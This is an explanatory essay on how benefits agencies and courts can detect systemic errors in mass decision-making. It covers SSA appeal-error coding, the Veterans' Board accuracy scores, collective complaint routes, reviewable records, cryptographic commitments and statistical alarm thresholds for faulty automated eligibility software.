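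Appeals also taught the judges little. According to *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021), the SSA had learned by the early 2000s that the reasons for sending cases back hardly changed over time. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) argues that American constitutional law should adopt Mashaw's idea, so that state courts handling evictions and debt claims would have to monitor and improve their own systems.

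### Counting the mistakes that appeals reveal

In March 2008 the Appeals Council began recording what had gone wrong in disability cases in a form that a computer could count. Ray and Lubbers (2015), in *A Government Success Story*, describe how the process worked:

1. Council members drew the SSA's rules as a decision tree with about 2,000 possible outcomes.
2. Staff reviewing a judge's decision answered questions, chosen from more than 500, about whether the judge had followed the rules.
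3. Analysts searched the answers for unusual patterns.
4. Lawyers examined a sample of at least 60 cases that fitted a pattern and reported to senior managers.
5. If particular judges kept making the same mistake, the Council gave them training on it. If nearly all judges made it, the Council considered whether the policy itself was unclear.

One claimant's appeal could contribute to a clearer rule for everyone. The Social Security Administration also publishes the most common reasons its Appeals Council sends cases back to judges. In the 2010 financial year, the top reason in *Top 10 Remand Reasons Cited by the AC* was that the judge had not properly assessed how a claimant's mental condition limited their ability to work.

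The share of cases that the Council sent back to judges fell from 21.8 per cent in 2010 to 14.3 per cent in 2014. Its staff handled an average of 146 requests each in 2013, up from 100 in 2011, an increase that Ray and Lubbers value at about $43 million a year. Ray helped to run the programme, however, so their assessment is not independent. The Council also decides which cases to send back, so the share could have fallen because the judges improved or because the Council became more lenient.

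Federal courts provide a more independent test. The Social Security Administration's *Court Remands as a Percentage of New Court Cases Filed* shows that the rate at which courts sent cases back fell from 49.5 per cent in 2010 to 37.2 per cent in 2013, then rose to 51.5 per cent in 2016. This rate divides the cases sent back in a year by the new cases filed that year, although many of the returned cases were filed earlier. Because filings were growing quickly, this exaggerates the improvement. Dividing by the previous year's filings gives 50.8 per cent for 2011, 42.6 per cent for 2013 and 50.0 per cent for 2016. The courts may have become stricter after 2013, but the improvement in the remand rate had disappeared by 2016.

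### An accuracy score that hid mistakes

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, had a programme that sounds similar. Lawyers checked a random 5 per cent of draft decisions and asked the judges to correct any legal errors. Random selection let Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues compare checked and unchecked decisions among more than 500,000 cases in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020). The checked decisions fared no better in later appeals.

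The Board nevertheless told Congress for over a decade that between 91 and 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that when the lawyers found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case came back to the Board nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans probably appealed the weakest decisions, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters of all decisions were wrong. But the lawyers were counting errors very leniently. Every error they recorded would have lowered the Board's accuracy score, which affected its funding.

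### One mistake or a common cause?

Gelbach and Marcus distinguish an error, such as a judge overlooking one doctor's note, from a problem, which is an underlying fault that keeps producing bad decisions. They suggest finding problems by sorting appeals into a table. The benefits agency might get this one, in which each figure is the share of complaints on a subject that the tribunal upheld:

| | Wrong address history | Payslips ignored | Earlier claims miscounted |
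|---|---|---|---|
| **Office A** | 42% | 11% | 9% |
| **Office B** | 39% | 36% | 12% |
| **Office C** | 44% | 10% | 8% |

Complaints about addresses often succeed at every office, so the likely cause is something the offices share, such as the software that matches people to their records. Office B is the only office where complaints about payslips often succeed, so a manager should find out what its caseworkers do differently. The categories have to be narrow, because a table of all successful appeals at each office would have mixed the two faults.

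Gelbach and Marcus know of no court that draws up such tables, but a large enough problem can be obvious without them. In the early 1980s the SSA stopped paying benefits to hundreds of thousands of disabled people. The share of cases that courts sent back rose from 19 per cent in 1980 to nearly 60 per cent in 1984, and it soon became clear that the SSA's policies on mental illness were at fault.

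### Legal routes from one case to many

An agency may see the pattern and do nothing. For years the US Social Security Administration (SSA) applied some court rulings only to the cases they decided, arguing that it had to run a uniform national programme. Courts responded by allowing large class actions, which forced it to decide many claims again. It eventually adopted a regulation requiring it to follow an appeals court's interpretation in later cases from the same part of the country, unless it plans to challenge that interpretation further. A similar rule for tribunal decisions would have required Australia's department to appeal the rulings against income averaging or obey them.

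Individual rulings can also become evidence in a collective case. In *Padro v. Astrue*, lawyers quoted dozens of court decisions to argue that several judges at the SSA's office in Queens, New York, systematically treated claimants unfairly. Courts had repeatedly criticised the office's chief judge, but the SSA removed him from that role only after the lawsuit, which covered about 4,000 people whose claims had been refused.

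In the EU, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as 171 French Uber drivers did. It also allows member states to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. In a 2022 case between Meta and a German consumer federation, the Court of Justice held that an organisation acting this way doesn't have to identify a particular victim in advance, because describing the affected group can be enough. Where national law permits such action, the welfare charity could challenge the agency's record-matching without first finding Ana. But the complaint must be about a breach of data protection law, so the charity couldn't use it to challenge a lawful decision to lower the cut-off.

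In Britain, designated organisations can make a "super-complaint", which asks regulators to examine a feature of a market, or of policing, that appears to harm the public significantly. It need not allege a breach of the law. In 2018 two campaign groups, Liberty and Southall Black Sisters, made a super-complaint that police were passing crime victims' details to immigration authorities. Two years later the police watchdogs recommended that officers stop sharing a domestic abuse victim's information when they only had doubts about her immigration status. Victims too frightened to call the police would never have complained themselves. Britain has no such procedure for benefits decisions.

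Some ombudsmen can open an inquiry without any complaint. Northern Ireland's public services ombudsman did so over Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and in 2021 found systemic maladministration. The department and its contractor had repeatedly failed to obtain or use further evidence about people's health. But officials can undermine an inquiry by misleading the investigator, as they did when Australia's ombudsman examined Robodebt.

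### Records that connect a case to the system

All these routes are easier if investigators can trace a decision back to its cause. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh propose keeping records at four stages: commissioning a system, building the model, making decisions and investigating the results. They call this reviewability, and base it on how courts review government decisions. The records are meant to let a reviewer examine the whole process, including what people did, without needing to understand everything inside the model.

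In Ana's case, the decision record would show that the software had attached the other woman's address to her file. The building record might show that the developers had tested the matching only on people with unusual names, and the commissioning record might show that the contract rewarded speed. Such records are expensive and may contain sensitive data. An agency can also keep extensive logs that leave out what an investigator needs, so somebody has to decide in advance which questions investigators should be able to answer from the records.

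In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue that organisations should use the impact assessments they already have to conduct to produce explanations in several layers. One layer describes the whole system, another its effects on groups, and another the individual decision. Ana's letter could then link to a page showing that renters are more likely to have a wrong address on file, which would give her a reason to check her own. But the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish these assessments, and an agency that hasn't looked for a fault can't explain it.

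### How to prove that everyone faced the same rule

Ana might also doubt that the agency used the formula it describes. Joshua Kroll and colleagues show in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) how an agency could prove this while keeping the formula secret. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before deciding any claims, the agency puts the formula and cut-off in a file, together with a long secret random number.
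2. It runs the file through a hash function, a procedure that turns any file into a short code, and publishes the code. This is the commitment. The agency can't later substitute another formula, because finding a second file with the same code is practically impossible. The random number stops outsiders from testing guesses at the formula until one matches.
3. When the agency decides Ana's claim, it makes another code from the facts in her file and lets her check that code against those facts.
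4. It gives her a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the committed formula, applied to her facts, produces her result.
5. Ana, or the charity, checks the proof with a computer program.

If a court later orders the agency to reveal the formula, the judge can run the file through the same function and check whether the code matches. The charity could also compare the codes in different people's letters. If managers secretly raised everyone's starting score from 40 to 48 without changing the cut-off, the code would change.

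The proof would not show that the formula was fair or lawful. Robodebt's division by 26 could have passed, because the department applied it consistently. The proof also can't show that the facts are true, so the other woman's address would pass too. A fixed formula can even include a rule that lowers the cut-off every quarter. The agency could still decide some claims by another method unless everyone received a proof and somebody checked that none were missing.

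The benefits agency's formula is simple enough to publish, and a dated public copy would serve most of the same purposes as a commitment. Commitments are more useful when an agency has a good reason to keep something secret, such as a pattern that fraud investigators look for.

### Equipping the benefits agency

If the agency wanted complaints like Ana's to lead to an inquiry when warranted, it would state in each letter the recipient's score, the cut-off, the facts that counted and the points for each. It would also give the version of the formula and matching software, state whether a caseworker had read the file, and name the official who approved that version. The agency would keep the same record for approvals. When Ana won, the reviewer would add the code "another person's record" to show why.

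Every month the agency would publish the number of applications, refusals and overrides for each region and version, and the number of successful complaints for each reason.

A single ruling should be enough to start an inquiry if the tribunal finds that the method itself is unlawful. The agency would then have 30 days to appeal or stop using the method. Factual mistakes need a numerical threshold, because some will occur every month. Suppose four people a month normally win because of another person's record. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of exactly k in a month is

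e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ ÷ k!

With an average of four a month, the chance of ten or more is about 0.8 per cent. If the agency tracks 20 reasons, each with the same average, it makes 240 comparisons a year and can expect about two false alarms. If a fault tripled the average to 12, a threshold of ten would catch it in the first month about 76 per cent of the time. A threshold of 12 would reduce false alarms to about one every four and a half years, but would catch the fault in the first month only 54 per cent of the time. Ten seems better, because a false alarm takes only a few days' work.

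In the month Ana wins, ten other people win for the same reason. Following the SSA's example, a team reads 60 files drawn at random from the 8,000 refusals in which this version of the software counted at least two moves. Nine contain somebody else's address. That suggests about 1,200 such files among the 8,000, though the sample is so small that the true number could easily be 500 or 1,900. The agency then reopens all 8,000 cases, including those of people who never complained. It can find these cases because it recorded which version of the software it used in each one.

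Meanwhile, someone must be able to stop the damage. A chief reviewer who doesn't work for the system's managers and whom they can't dismiss could suspend refusals based on that version for 30 days. Payments would continue. The minister could end the suspension early, but only by publishing the reasons. Caseworkers would have to decide roughly 10,000 high-scoring claims that month without the score, which at half an hour each would take about 32 full-time staff. If the agency didn't have that many, it could pay the applicants provisionally and check their claims later.

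The chief reviewer's budget shouldn't depend on how few mistakes the team finds, or the agency could end up with an accuracy score like the Veterans' Board's. But Ho and colleagues point out that independent reviewers from outside the division that decides cases may know less about the work, and that staff may not trust their feedback.

### People who never complain

Complaints can mislead even a well-equipped agency. Suppose a fault causes a system to wrongly refuse 600 people with permanent homes and 600 without. If 10 per cent of the first group complain and 1 per cent of the second, the agency receives 60 complaints from people with homes and six from people without. It might conclude that the fault mostly affects people with homes. Smith notes that many people don't know what rights they have, let alone when somebody has infringed them.

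Decisions that nobody appeals can also be wrong. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which errors were about as common in cases that nobody appealed as in cases overall. The Appeals Council checked between about 3,700 and 7,100 randomly chosen cases a year from 2011 to 2014, but these were mostly awards. As of 2015, it hoped to start random checks of refusals that claimants hadn't appealed, but had not yet done so.

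The benefits agency could check 300 random refusals and 300 random approvals every month, and include some planted errors to test whether the checkers were paying attention. If 3 per cent of refusals are wrong, a year of checks would estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. At an hour each, the checks would take 7,200 hours a year, or about four full-time staff, which is a modest cost for an agency that decides a million claims a year. Building the records and reopening thousands of cases would probably cost more.

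The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that an agency with only enough staff to check a small sample of its decisions could use AI to evaluate every decision continuously. The Appeals Council already used software to flag decisions that might contain certain errors, and had people review each one before the Council acted. Random checks would still be necessary, because software that looks for known errors can miss new ones.

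Even random checks of decisions leave out people who gave up before the agency decided anything. The agency could call a random sample of people who started the form but never submitted it, ask why they stopped, and help those who are eligible finish it.
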